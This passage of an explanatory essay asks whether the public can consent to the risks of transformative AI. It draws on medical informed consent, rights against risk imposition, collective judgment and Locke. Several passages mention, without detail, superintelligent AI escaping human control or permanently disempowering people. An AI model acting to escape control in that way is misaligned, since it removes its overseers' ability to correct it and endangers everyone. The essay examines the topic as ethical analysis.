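# Can societies consent to the risks of transformative AI?

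## What does it mean to say that nobody consented to AI risk?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The few companies that train the most capable AI models are called frontier developers, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They hope to build superintelligence within years, though some of their employees and leaders think it could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm to a large part of humanity, and it is existential when the harm is extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future.

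The companies developing transformative AI did not ask the rest of the world before they started, and critics increasingly fault them for it. Whether they had to ask is a new case of old problems in ethics and political philosophy about when one person may expose another to danger and who may decide for everybody.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the complaint with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close family members when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes, at a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. Nobody has a reliable probability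 of disaster for a new AI model, the risk extends to eight billion people, and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people at risk.

Häggström thinks each of these differences makes Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. The difference in stakes doesn't establish this by itself, because GPT-5 could also do far more good than saving five minutes, and a larger benefit normally counts in favour of taking a risk. Higher stakes strengthen the duty only if the possible loss grows more than the possible gain. OpenAI did release GPT-5, and no catastrophe followed, but a jump with a 1% risk of failure would usually land safely too. The part of the story that matters for consent is that the driver doesn't ask the passengers.

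In September 2026, the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies were guilty of "a form of tyranny" for building superintelligence "without the permission or consent of the people". Torres imagines the chief executive of a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing that a new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America, and says the authorities would rush to stop him. Four days after the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said that researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He added that private companies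 should not be making this decision alone.

### How large do insiders say the risk is?

Coxon's former colleagues did not contradict him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. He replied that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team there, added that more senior employees are more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Häggström notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already given a range of 10 to 25% in 2023.

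AI researchers as a group give lower estimates, which vary widely. A 2023 survey asked them for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Experts who disagree this much have no shared method for estimating the risk, so Hubinger's figure is best read as one well-placed person's judgement.

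The worry looks much rarer when researchers are asked a different question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use, misinformation or jobs. This is weaker evidence against Hubinger than it looks, because someone can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The researchers also answered in the summer of 2024, before two years of rapid progress.

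Some critics doubt the warnings about AI risk. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the idea that its products could end humanity, and that journalists defer to the people who build the technology as if they must know best. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to unwelcome evidence by sowing doubt. The AI firms, he writes, flood the debate with potential future risks. Coxon can answer the cruder charge that the warnings are marketing, since he left two months before his shares would have vested, as he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). But Ball suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myth, in which case the warnings could be sincere and still wrong.

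Some of the complaint would survive even if the sceptics were right, according to the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He does not believe that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he still condemns the companies, partly because such agents can do great damage without being superintelligent, and partly because of what the companies' own staff say they believe. A man who points a gun at a crowd and pulls the trigger, believing that one chamber in ten is loaded, has acted appallingly even if the gun turns out to be empty, but he has not put the crowd in danger. Similarly, if the true risk of extinction is close to zero, the companies can still be accused of recklessness, but not of exposing everyone to extinction. The complaint also does not depend on Hubinger's 10%, since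 the passenger in the taxi refused at 1%.

### What consent does

By consenting, a person makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong them. For example, a surgeon who cuts open a patient commits an assault unless the patient has agreed to the treatment. Philosophers describe this as a power to change the moral situation, and *Consent and Normativity* notes that almost everyone accepts that valid consent has this power. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes consenting as releasing someone else from a duty.

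Consent is valid only if the person is informed, acts voluntarily and is competent to decide. A passenger who says yes to the jump has not validly agreed if the driver falsely told her the bridge was coming down, locked the doors until she gave in, or asked her when she was too drunk to understand. Medicine took these conditions most seriously, in part because doctors had experimented on people without meeting them. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts.

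Consent can be express, tacit or hypothetical. The passenger consents expressly when she says "go on, then". She consents tacitly, through her conduct, to the ordinary hazards of traffic when she gets into the taxi. Hypothetical consent is agreement that people have not given but would give under stated conditions, such as full information. The driver relies on it if his passengers are asleep and he reasons that they would say yes if he woke them. According to *Flawed Consent*, tacit consent can be fully valid, but it is much more controversial whether hypothetical consent can ever replace actual consent. One reason for doubt is that the driver could wake his passengers and ask them.

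No frontier developer has sought the public's express consent. Defenders sometimes infer tacit consent from the hundreds of millions of people who chose to use chatbots, but those people agreed at most to use a particular product on its terms, not to the training of a far more powerful successor. Any danger from that successor would also reach people who never used a chatbot. It is harder to dismiss the argument from hypothetical consent, which holds that people would perhaps accept the risk if they understood how much disease and poverty AI might end. Anyone who argues this must explain under what conditions people would agree, and why that hypothetical agreement should bind someone who actually refuses.

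Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs, and everyone does it constantly. Driving to the shops puts pedestrians in slight danger, and no driver asks them first. Häggström grants that he would not object if a taxi driver proposed a manoeuvre with a fatal-crash probability of 10<sup>-30</sup>. So the fact that nobody consented to AI risk does not by itself show that anyone did wrong. It counts against anyone only if this particular risk needs consent, and showing that requires an argument about its size, its purpose and people's opportunity to avoid it.

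### Three questions inside one complaint

People who say that nobody consented to AI risk may mean that the potential benefits don't justify the risk. They may mean that even a justified risk wrongs the people who have to risk their lives. Or they may mean that AI companies had no right to make the decision. It is better to consider these claims separately.

Who decides is a question of legitimacy. Legitimacy is a body's right to make a decision for others, regardless of whether the decision is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction for states between de facto authority, which a state has when it keeps order and people generally obey it, and normative authority. A company with enough chips, money and engineers has the power to decide for everybody, but whether it has the right to do so is a separate question.

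A repair in a block of flats shows how the three differ. The gas pipe in the basement is worn, and one resident, a gas fitter, replaces it one afternoon without telling anybody. The work carries a small chance of an explosion, but leaving the old pipe in place through the winter carries a larger one, so the risk was worth taking. It is less clear whether he wronged his neighbours. He made all of them safer over the winter, but the woman upstairs would have taken her baby out for the afternoon if he had told her, and she has a grievance even though nothing went wrong. He also had no right to decide, because the pipe belongs to the residents' association and his skill as a gas fitter does not entitle him to act for it.

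Suppose he had gone to the association, and the members had listened and voted to leave the pipe until spring to save money. The right body would have made a bad decision. Or they might have approved the work and, to keep it cheap, run a temporary supply through the bedroom of the one tenant who voted against it. The work would be worth doing and the vote would have followed the rules, but that tenant could still say that the others had put the danger on him.

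Whether the risk from AI is worth taking, who has the right to decide, and what the public wants are separate questions, but it is easy to answer one and assume that the others follow. The researchers Coxon describes, who stay because a rival would otherwise get there first, have a reason, perhaps a good one, to think their own work is worth the risk. That reason gives them no more right to decide for everyone than the fitter had. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, has said that he would not halt AI development over a chance of extinction below 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Someone who agrees with him about what is worth risking could still think that people should have been asked. Torres's charge of tyranny concerns the right to decide, so it would stand even if superintelligence turned out to be safe. Torres's further claim that "we don't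 want that future" is about public opinion, which polls can test.

### Which risks are at issue?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that when people give a probability of "doom", some mean human extinction, some mean existential catastrophe and others mean permanent disempowerment. With disempowerment, or loss of control, people may survive, but AI systems decide what happens, and people cannot reverse this with a later vote. Extinction and loss of control would also harm the developers, including Hubinger and Amodei. This somewhat weakens the familiar complaint against industry that owners keep the profit and leave the danger to others. But developers who accept the risk for themselves cannot consent for everyone else, just as a taxi driver who is willing to die cannot consent for his passengers.

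Mass harm through misuse differs because it depends on somebody else's choice. A criminal or a government uses AI to build a weapon or attack computer networks, and shares the blame with the company that supplied the AI. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts who put cyberattacks and weapons development among the top priorities. They judged catastrophic outcomes from AI at least 10% likely over the next five years, with "catastrophic" defined as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. That threshold is much lower than extinction, and a single very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so their 10% and Hubinger's 10% are estimates of very different things. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, said that the public bears the brunt of AI harm and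 has limited power to reduce it.

Another concern is economic change that people cannot opt out of. The word "risk" fits this change badly, because it may happen even when everything goes to plan. Häggström expects successful AI to "wreak havoc in every sector of the labor market" and to transform the rest of society too. Going ahead without clear democratic consent seems to him unjust on its face, even though he doubts that medical informed consent can be extended to a whole population, because giving each person a veto would stop almost any large project.

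One objection is that markets often disrupt people's lives without their consent. A supermarket doesn't need permission from the grocer across the road to open, and most people don't think it wrongs him by doing so. But the grocer can still take up another trade, and a legislature had time to write the rules he competes under and can still change them. If a technology displaced most occupations within a few years, workers would have far fewer trades to turn to and legislatures would have much less time to respond. It is debatable whether that difference in scale makes consent necessary. Even if a company could prove that its next model would never hurt anyone, that would answer the passenger in the taxi but not the people whose work the model is meant to replace.

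## Can everyone give informed consent to a risk that no one can avoid?

Medicine has the most developed practice of consent. Could AI companies treat the public as a surgeon treats a patient? The surgeon explains the operation and its dangers, checks that the patient understands, puts no pressure on her, and stops if she says no. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights, requires "free and informed consent" to any health intervention. It also lets the person withdraw consent at any time, as *Mandatory Vaccination during the Period of a Pandemic* notes.

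Not every intervention requires the full consent procedure. A nurse taking blood doesn't explain the remote dangers of a clean needle at length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for robust consent is greater when an intervention is riskier, more controversial or more life-changing, and when the practitioner has conflicts of interest or little supervision. By those measures, building superintelligence calls for very robust consent. Hypothetically, a frontier developer could seek it by mailing a consent form to every adult on Earth before training its next model.

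The developer would first have to decide what to put on the consent form. Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what the profession customarily mentions, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. AI developers have no settled custom to follow, and they can't tailor billions of forms. But a reasonable person would surely want to know that Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10%, and that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger has said both publicly, so a developer could include them, but it would have no equivalent of the complication rate that a surgeon's patient usually gets, which is based on thousands of earlier operations.

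### What "informed" can mean when experts disagree

People can give informed consent even when some of the risks are unknown. A volunteer can validly agree to take a drug whose side effects doctors don't yet know because research on it is at an early stage. In *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) make a similar point about nanomaterials, very finely engineered substances whose toxicity scientists had not settled. They note that medicines also show unexpected side effects after they go on sale, and that people in clinical trials accept even more uncertainty. They conclude that uncertainty calls for an open discussion of what nobody knows.

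Disagreement among experts makes informed consent even harder. Suppose a woman whose son has an incurable disease would accept up to a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for a good chance of a cure. One expert tells her the risk is 0.01% and another tells her it is 10%. She knows what she values, but her answer depends on which expert she believes, and she has no good way to choose. Actual estimates vary at least as widely. The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave figures from 0% to 100%.

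In *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) explains why patients seldom have to decide about a risk without an agreed estimate of its size. Deciding about a risk involves estimating how large it is and evaluating whether it is worth taking. Doctors can usually make the estimate because they test treatments under controlled conditions and prescribe them for narrow purposes. The patient then evaluates the risk, since she is the authority on whether it is worth taking. The risk of a new technology depends on who will use it, how, and what else might go wrong. Assessors make different assumptions about all of these, so nobody can give the public an agreed estimate to evaluate.

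Asveld concludes that technology needs a more extensive consent procedure than medicine, but that each individual should have less decisive authority than a patient has. The procedure should be more extensive partly because people disagree more about the aims of technology than about the aim of curing disease. Dutch opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, dismissed them as "games-antennas for addicted consumers". The case for giving individuals less authority is weaker. Experts may well estimate a risk better than lay people, even when they disagree with one another, but that doesn't make them better judges of whether a 1% chance of extinction is acceptable.

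The woman could still consent by saying that she knows nobody can tell her the size of the risk and that she accepts it anyway. Some philosophers hold that consent remains valid when people know they understand something poorly and decide to go ahead. But then the form has to describe the size of the risk as unknown. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, explains that people always consent to something under a particular description, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to its consequences or its more specific features. Someone who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news. Similarly, someone who ticks a box accepting "a small risk of serious harm" has not agreed to a 10% chance that everyone dies.

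A longer consent form would not solve this. O'Neill thinks that patients already receive more information than they have the time or expertise to absorb, and that adding more detail makes the problem worse. People in medical trials often overestimate the benefits to themselves and underestimate the risks, even after someone has explained both in plain language. The risk also falls on more than two billion children, who are too young to give informed consent.

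### Refusing a risk that reaches everyone

Consent must also be voluntary, but a choice can be voluntary even without a good alternative. A patient who will die without an unpleasant drug can validly agree to take it. On one view, consent is involuntary when the offer itself unfairly removes options, as when a robber says "your money or your life". A developer might tell the public that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and ask whether they would prefer it to be built by a company that takes safety seriously. This may accurately describe the choice that a single company can offer. But the companies together created the race and so removed the option of a world where no one is building superintelligence yet, which means that people who prefer the most careful company have not thereby consented to the race.

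Doctors must respect a patient's refusal even when it is badly informed. If a patient turns down a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood a simple fact, and there is no time to correct him, they still may not operate. By contrast, a person who refuses the risk from AI gains nothing unless her refusal stops the project, because the risk would reach her wherever she went. Spruit and colleagues observe that "reflection cannot compensate for an absence of alternatives".

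People who said yes would also have less control than patients do. A patient can change her mind about even an irreversible operation until the anaesthetic takes effect. Nobody knows when the last chance to stop developing a superintelligence would come, and after a permanent loss of control no one could withdraw. So even if every adult agreed, they might not keep the power to withdraw that the Oviedo Convention gives patients.

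The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Spruit and colleagues draw on, argues that informed consent does not work for groups. One reason is that a surgeon needs consent from only one patient, while a company building a factory or a road often can't say exactly who will be affected. Extinction is unusual in this respect because it would affect everyone alive.

Hansson's next reason applies fully to AI. A patient can stop her operation by refusing consent, but if everyone affected by a large project had that veto, hardly any such project would go ahead. Even if only one adult in a million refused to sign the developer's form, there would be more than 5,000 vetoes. If the project goes ahead despite the refusals, the people who refused face the same risk as the people who agreed, and it is hard to see what the consent procedure did for them. If a surgeon polled the ward and most patients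 voted to operate on a woman who voted against it, he still wouldn't have her consent. A majority may be a good basis for a public decision, but calling it consent hides the fact that the minority were exposed to a risk they had refused.

Hansson's main objection is that under informed consent, people can only accept or reject a finished proposal and have no part in working out the alternatives. People who are asked "May we train this model?" cannot choose slower development, an international project, or AI systems that do medical research and little else. Hansson does think companies can seek informed consent from individuals they deal with directly, such as employees and customers. An AI company could get it from people who volunteer to test a product, but not from the public at large.

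One reply to Hansson is that people could have power over a group decision in proportion to what they stand to lose, rather than either a full veto or nothing. If a new road would demolish one family's home and make another family's street slightly noisier, the first family should have much more say, perhaps even a veto. This is a sensible way to handle uneven harms, and it might give translators more say than pensioners over the automation of translation. It helps much less with extinction, where everyone stands to lose their life. If that is enough for a veto, everyone has one and nothing can go ahead. If it isn't, everyone gets roughly an equal say, which is closer to a vote than to consent. People's vital interests may also conflict, because a dying patient who hopes for a cure from AI has her life at stake too.

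O'Neill suggests seeking consent in two stages. The public would first approve a system, such as the rules for a genetic database, and individuals would then consent to particular uses of their own data within it. Iceland's national genetic database used such a process, though critics objected to how the public stage went. O'Neill argues that for this to work, people need simple ways to check that what they agreed to is what happens. Many uses of AI could follow the same process. For example, a legislature could set rules for medical chatbots, and each patient could decide whether to use one. But there is no second stage for a risk of extinction, because no individual can later opt out of it.

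None of this shows that a public decision about risk must be illegitimate. Changes to traffic rules can greatly affect how many people die, and most people don't think every citizen has to consent to them. But a public authority normally makes those changes, and citizens can hold it to account, whereas a frontier AI developer is a private company.

### A right against risk would forbid driving

Perhaps the form is unnecessary, and people simply have a right that others not expose them to a risk of death. Such a right seems to follow from a right not to be killed. But almost everything people do puts someone at risk. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024), Smith gives the example of making toast. The toaster might start a fire that kills the neighbour, though the chance is perhaps one in billions. A right against all risk would therefore forbid making toast,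 as well as driving. If every resident could veto every driver, the result would be "a society of stalemates", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

An obvious repair is to limit the right to risks above a threshold. Smith uses one in 500,000 as an illustration, but it is unclear where such a number would come from. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that theories of rights traditionally have no such minimum for the size of a harm. Stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so it would be odd if imposing a small enough chance of death did not.

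Smith shows that choosing the number isn't the only difficulty, because an act can be unacceptable even when its risk is below the threshold. Suppose a man puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing the stranger is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold. Yet a bystander could rightly use force to stop him, but not to stop someone making toast. Nozick thought the difference was that Russian roulette has no social value and is not a normal part of life. Smith is not persuaded, because making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and Russian roulette would not become acceptable if a town made it a treasured tradition.

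A threshold can also encourage people to spread a danger more widely. In another of Smith's cases, taken from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would have a one in a thousand chance of harm, or in a river, where a million people downstream would each have a one in a million chance. Dumping it in the river keeps each person's risk very low, but the chance that somebody is harmed is nearly two in three.

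Extinction differs from the river case because it would happen to everyone, so each person's risk equals the whole risk. The median answer among AI researchers was 5%, which is 25,000 times Smith's illustrative threshold, so the exact threshold hardly matters. It helps the companies only if the true risk is tiny, as some sceptics believe, so the argument again depends on disputed estimates. Developers could also divide the risk between actions. If a thousand training runs each carried a one in a million chance of extinction, each would pass the test, but together they would carry about a one in a thousand chance. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, finds the same pattern in car exhaust. One car's fumes don't noticeably damage anyone's health, but the fumes of many cars do, so only general regulation can control the danger.

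Smith's own solution is to judge some risks by how abnormal the harm would be. If the toaster killed the neighbour, that would call for a special explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak, but the roulette player killing the stranger would not, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers. On this view, people have a right not to be exposed to harms that would be a normal result of someone else's action, however improbable.

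This idea might settle the case of AI even if people can't agree on a probability. If a company builds a system far more capable than its creators, with no method for controlling its aims, a loss of control would arguably need no special explanation. Someone who thinks current methods are adequate would reply that a catastrophe would require several surprising failures at once, which makes it more like the toaster fire. The two sides would still disagree about what would have to go wrong, but researchers can investigate that. The idea is less helpful for superintelligence, because engineers have no experience of one operating normally.

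The other standard repair is to accept that every imposed risk infringes a right, but to hold that people may sometimes infringe rights for a good enough reason if they compensate the victim. Someone who falls suddenly ill may take a neighbour's medicine to save his own life if there is no time to ask, but he should replace it afterwards. For risks, compensation could mean paying everyone who bears the risk or paying only those it harms.

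If people had to pay for every risk they impose, ordinary activities would still be impossible. A driver would owe a tiny sum to every pedestrian on every trip, and working out who was owed what would make driving unworkable. Requiring payment only for actual harm avoids this problem, but then a man who plays Russian roulette on a stranger owes nothing if the gun doesn't fire, even though he has supposedly infringed the stranger's rights.

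Compensation also has limits. Nobody can compensate the dead, but after an ordinary fatal accident a court can order payment to the family, and the prospect of paying makes people more careful. If AI killed everyone, there would be no family to receive compensation, no court to order it and no company to pay it, so promising it costs nothing.

A developer could instead pay everyone in advance. At $10,000 each, this would cost about $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. Even then, the developer would be imposing the risk without consent on anyone who would not have accepted $10,000.

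People impose the risks of ordinary driving on one another and most of them gain from it, which is a better defence of driving than either repair. A pedestrian today may be a driver tomorrow. The risk from superintelligence is not mutual, since a farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on an engineer in San Francisco. She might still gain from cheaper medicine or faster growth. But Steigleder argues that a society that permits dangerous practices for everyone's benefit must also act as an insurer and help those who are harmed. A society could not meet that duty if superintelligence caused its extinction.

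### Does delay need consent too?

Delaying superintelligence can also harm people who haven't agreed to the delay. About 60 million people die every year, and if superintelligence could cure most diseases, some of those who die during a delay would otherwise have lived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled this loss in years of life expectancy. If developing superintelligence and delaying it both require everyone's consent, both are wrong because neither has it, and requiring consent can't help anyone decide between them.

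The usual answer is that causing harm differs from failing to prevent it. Suppose one passenger in the taxi is having a heart attack and the hospital is on the far side of the bridge. If the driver waits and the passenger dies, the heart attack has killed him, but if the driver jumps and the car falls into the river, the driver has killed everyone. Consenting means releasing someone from a duty. The driver has a duty not to risk his passengers' lives, so he needs their agreement to jump. He needs the sick passenger's agreement to wait only if he had a duty to that passenger to jump.

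Medicine also treats doing something to a person differently from withholding a possible benefit. A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, but a drug company doesn't need permission to abandon a promising compound from the people it might have cured. Patients who badly want the next available kidney don't gain a right to it by refusing to wait their turn.

But failing to help can also be wrong. Steigleder thinks people have some rights to assistance. He suggests that a parent driving a dying child to hospital may break the speed limit, but only as far as the parent can still control the extra danger to others. He leaves open whether, in particular emergencies, a very good chance of saving people could justify a smaller risk of severe harm to others. Disease in general is not an emergency of that kind. Without a plan for aligning a superintelligence, it is also hard to argue that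 the danger is under control.

Steigleder allows permanent risky practices if they prevent greater risks that nothing else could prevent. A defender of rapid development could argue that ageing is such a risk, since it will kill nearly everyone who doesn't die of something else first. That argument would be serious if superintelligence were the only way to slow ageing, but it is much weaker if narrower AI systems that are unlikely to escape control could do most of the same medical research a few years later.

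The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it is a better defense for a company that holds back than for a government that bans development, because the company only declines to help, while the government stops others from helping. Someone who restrains a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns can't excuse himself by saying that the sea caused the death. But if the lifeguard could reach the swimmer only by speeding across a crowded beach in a truck, stopping him would protect the people on the beach, and the swimmer would have no right to a rescue that endangered them.

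Many utilitarians reject the distinction and just compare the deaths on each side. Even someone who accepts it has to count the swimmer's death as a reason not to stop the truck. The government therefore doesn't need the consent of everyone who might die during a delay, but it must show that the danger it prevents is serious enough to justify making them wait.

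## Can a society consent as a single body?

Neither building superintelligence nor delaying it could get the consent of every individual. But perhaps a society could accept the risk as a single body, as a club or a country agrees to things some of its members oppose. Ryan Greenblatt and Matthew Barnett disagreed about this in June 2025, in the comments under Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), a post that proposes legal rights for AI agents. Greenblatt, who works on ways to stop untrustworthy AI systems from escaping human control, wrote that a substantial risk of violent disempowerment "could be acceptable" if people "broadly consented" to it in exchange for the benefits of AI, but he doubted that they had. Barnett replied that consent makes sense for individuals in specific circumstances but "becomes less coherent when applied broadly to society as a whole". He asked whether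 society had consented to agriculture or the industrial revolution, and concluded that collective consent in such cases is neither meaningful nor achievable.

Calling collective consent meaningless is a different objection from calling it unachievable. If the idea makes no sense, nobody can blame AI companies for going ahead without consent, but if it makes sense and consent is just hard to get, perhaps they should have tried to get it, or waited. Barnett doubts only that a whole society can consent the way an individual does. He doesn't dismiss consent in general, and thinks the strongest argument that developing AI might be immoral is that AI systems may not consent to how people use them.

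### Who decided on the industrial revolution?

Agriculture fits Barnett's argument well. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, over thousands of years, and a family that planted a little more barley each spring was not choosing cities and kings for its descendants. Nobody knew there was a choice to make, so nobody could have held a vote. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume gives a similar account of how government began. People obeyed a chieftain's orders in particular emergencies because they found them useful, and obeying him became a habit without anyone ever agreeing to submit in general.

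The industrial revolution fits less well. Nobody chose it as a whole either, but the British Parliament decided many parts of it. Parliament passed thousands of acts enclosing common land, approved railways line by line, and in 1812 made it a capital crime to break stocking frames, the knitting machines that textile workers were smashing. Those workers clearly knew there was something to decide. Parliament could have asked working men for their consent, but most of them could not vote, so it went ahead without it.

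Building superintelligence is more like building a railway than like the spread of barley. A few companies are doing it on purpose, and each large training run has a budget, a start date and executives who approve it. Barnett could reply that no single company decides whether transformative AI arrives, since a rival would build it anyway. But Parliament could refuse a railway no matter how many promoters wanted to build one. Governments could refuse a training run too, though they would have to act together because some rivals are in different countries.

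Even a complete absence of consent in the past wouldn't settle what people owe one another now. John Locke faced a similar argument from defenders of absolute monarchy, who pointed out that history offers few examples of free people meeting to set up a government. His *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives some examples, including Rome and Venice, but also replies that past practice is weak evidence of what is right. Doctors treated patients for centuries without their informed consent, and few people now conclude from this that informed consent is incoherent. Barnett needs to show that a society's consent is impossible, not just rare, which requires an argument about what groups can do.

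### Who speaks when a group agrees

On the simplest account, a group consents when each of its members does. "The passengers agreed to the jump" means that every passenger said yes. A society could in principle consent in this sense, but it never would, because one refusal is enough to prevent it.

On the other account, the group itself consents. A company's board can approve a merger even if three directors vote against it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert points out that someone who says "We want to win" doesn't just mean that each of us wants to win. She explains such statements by joint commitment, in which people commit themselves as a body and each then owes it to the others to do their part. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 160* gives the example of someone who no longer feels like going to a meeting. Her change of mind doesn't cancel her obligation to go, which normally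 lasts until the group ends it together or she withdraws in some recognised way. Gilbert applies the same idea to whole political societies, whose members are jointly committed to upholding their institutions, according to a review of her 2006 book *A Theory of Political Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

If Gilbert is right, a decision "we" made can bind a citizen who opposed it. But a commitment to uphold a country's institutions is not obviously a commitment to accept any danger they approve. And a farmer in Malawi and an engineer in San Francisco have made no joint commitment about AI.

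The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit put more weight on organisation. In List's *Collective Wisdom*, a random crowd of pedestrians in a town centre is not an agent, because it cannot form a judgement as a group. A court with several judges can, for example by a vote or an agreed method of deliberation. By this test, a country with a working legislature can consent. Humanity is closer to the pedestrians, because it has the United Nations but no settled way to permit or refuse a training run.

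So Barnett's charge of incoherence is too strong, at least for organised societies. But a group must also be able to combine its members' opinions into a consistent position, and sometimes it can't do that without overruling most members.

### Majorities that contradict one another

Suppose the members of a legislature agree that development of superintelligence should proceed only if the risk is below a limit they have set and people can't get the same benefits more safely later. The legislature has three blocs of equal size. The Builders think both conditions hold. The Delayers think the risk is low enough, but they also think narrower AI systems could provide the benefits more safely in a few years. The Doubters agree with the Builders that waiting wouldn't help, but think the risk is too high.

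| | The risk is below the limit | We cannot get the benefits more safely later | Proceed, since both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delayers | Yes | No | No |
| Doubters | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The legislature as a whole is inconsistent even though every bloc is consistent, because two-thirds of its members accept each condition and two-thirds reject the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma, and List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, credit its discovery to legal scholars who noticed it in courts. In a contract case, most judges may find that the contract was valid and most may find that the defendant broke it, yet most may also find that he is not liable.

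List and Pettit proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that work whatever consistent views the members hold, give every member equal weight, and treat any two propositions alike if the same members support them. No such rule can guarantee the group views that are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them. The three blocs show why. Two blocs think the risk is below the limit, two think waiting would not help, and two deny that both are true. A rule that meets the requirements must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them all, the legislature contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, including the denial that both conditions hold, it must accept that both hold, because it has to take a view either way. It then accepts the two conditions it has rejected.

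Groups avoid this problem by giving something up. If the legislature voted only on the conditions and accepted whatever follows from them, development would proceed against the wishes of two-thirds of its members. If it voted only on whether to proceed, development would stop, but the majority would not share a reason for stopping it. It could also require more than two-thirds support for any proposition, which List and Pettit report guarantees consistency when there are three propositions. Here none of the propositions gets that much support, so the legislature would have no view. But a training run either happens or it doesn't, so someone would have to decide in advance what happens when the legislature has no view. At present, the company usually goes ahead.

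Voting on each condition separately can even approve a proposal that every voter opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They think they should do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition and so opposes the sacrifice, but every condition passes by two votes to one. A society that decided about AI this way could "consent" to a risk that none of its members accepts.

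Groups can still make decisions despite this dilemma. Courts and committees can choose a procedure beforehand, and a single vote on whether to proceed avoids the contradiction because voters aren't asked about the reasons. But a pollster who finds that one majority says the risk is tolerable and another says delay wouldn't help can't infer that the public agrees to go ahead.

### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

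A voting procedure can establish what a society has decided, but not why the decision should bind someone who voted against it. A group can give away only what belongs to it. The residents' association in a block of flats can let a telephone company put a mast on the roof, which the association owns, but it can't consent to an operation on one of the residents. Each person similarly has her own claim not to be killed. A society's consent can release an AI company from its duty to her only if she has given her society that power.

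Locke thought that members of a political community had given it such a power, at least over many matters. Everyone who forms a community consents to join it, and by joining agrees to let the majority decide. He thought no society could last otherwise, since illness, business and differences of opinion make unanimity "next to impossible". So the majority's authority over a dissenter comes from the dissenter's own earlier consent.

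However, most people never joined their society; they were born into it and stayed. Locke replied that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory, even by lodging there for a week or travelling freely on the highway, tacitly consents to obey its laws. As Essential Scholars (2022) remarks, most people must then have consented by doing something that "does not much look, smell, or sound like consent".

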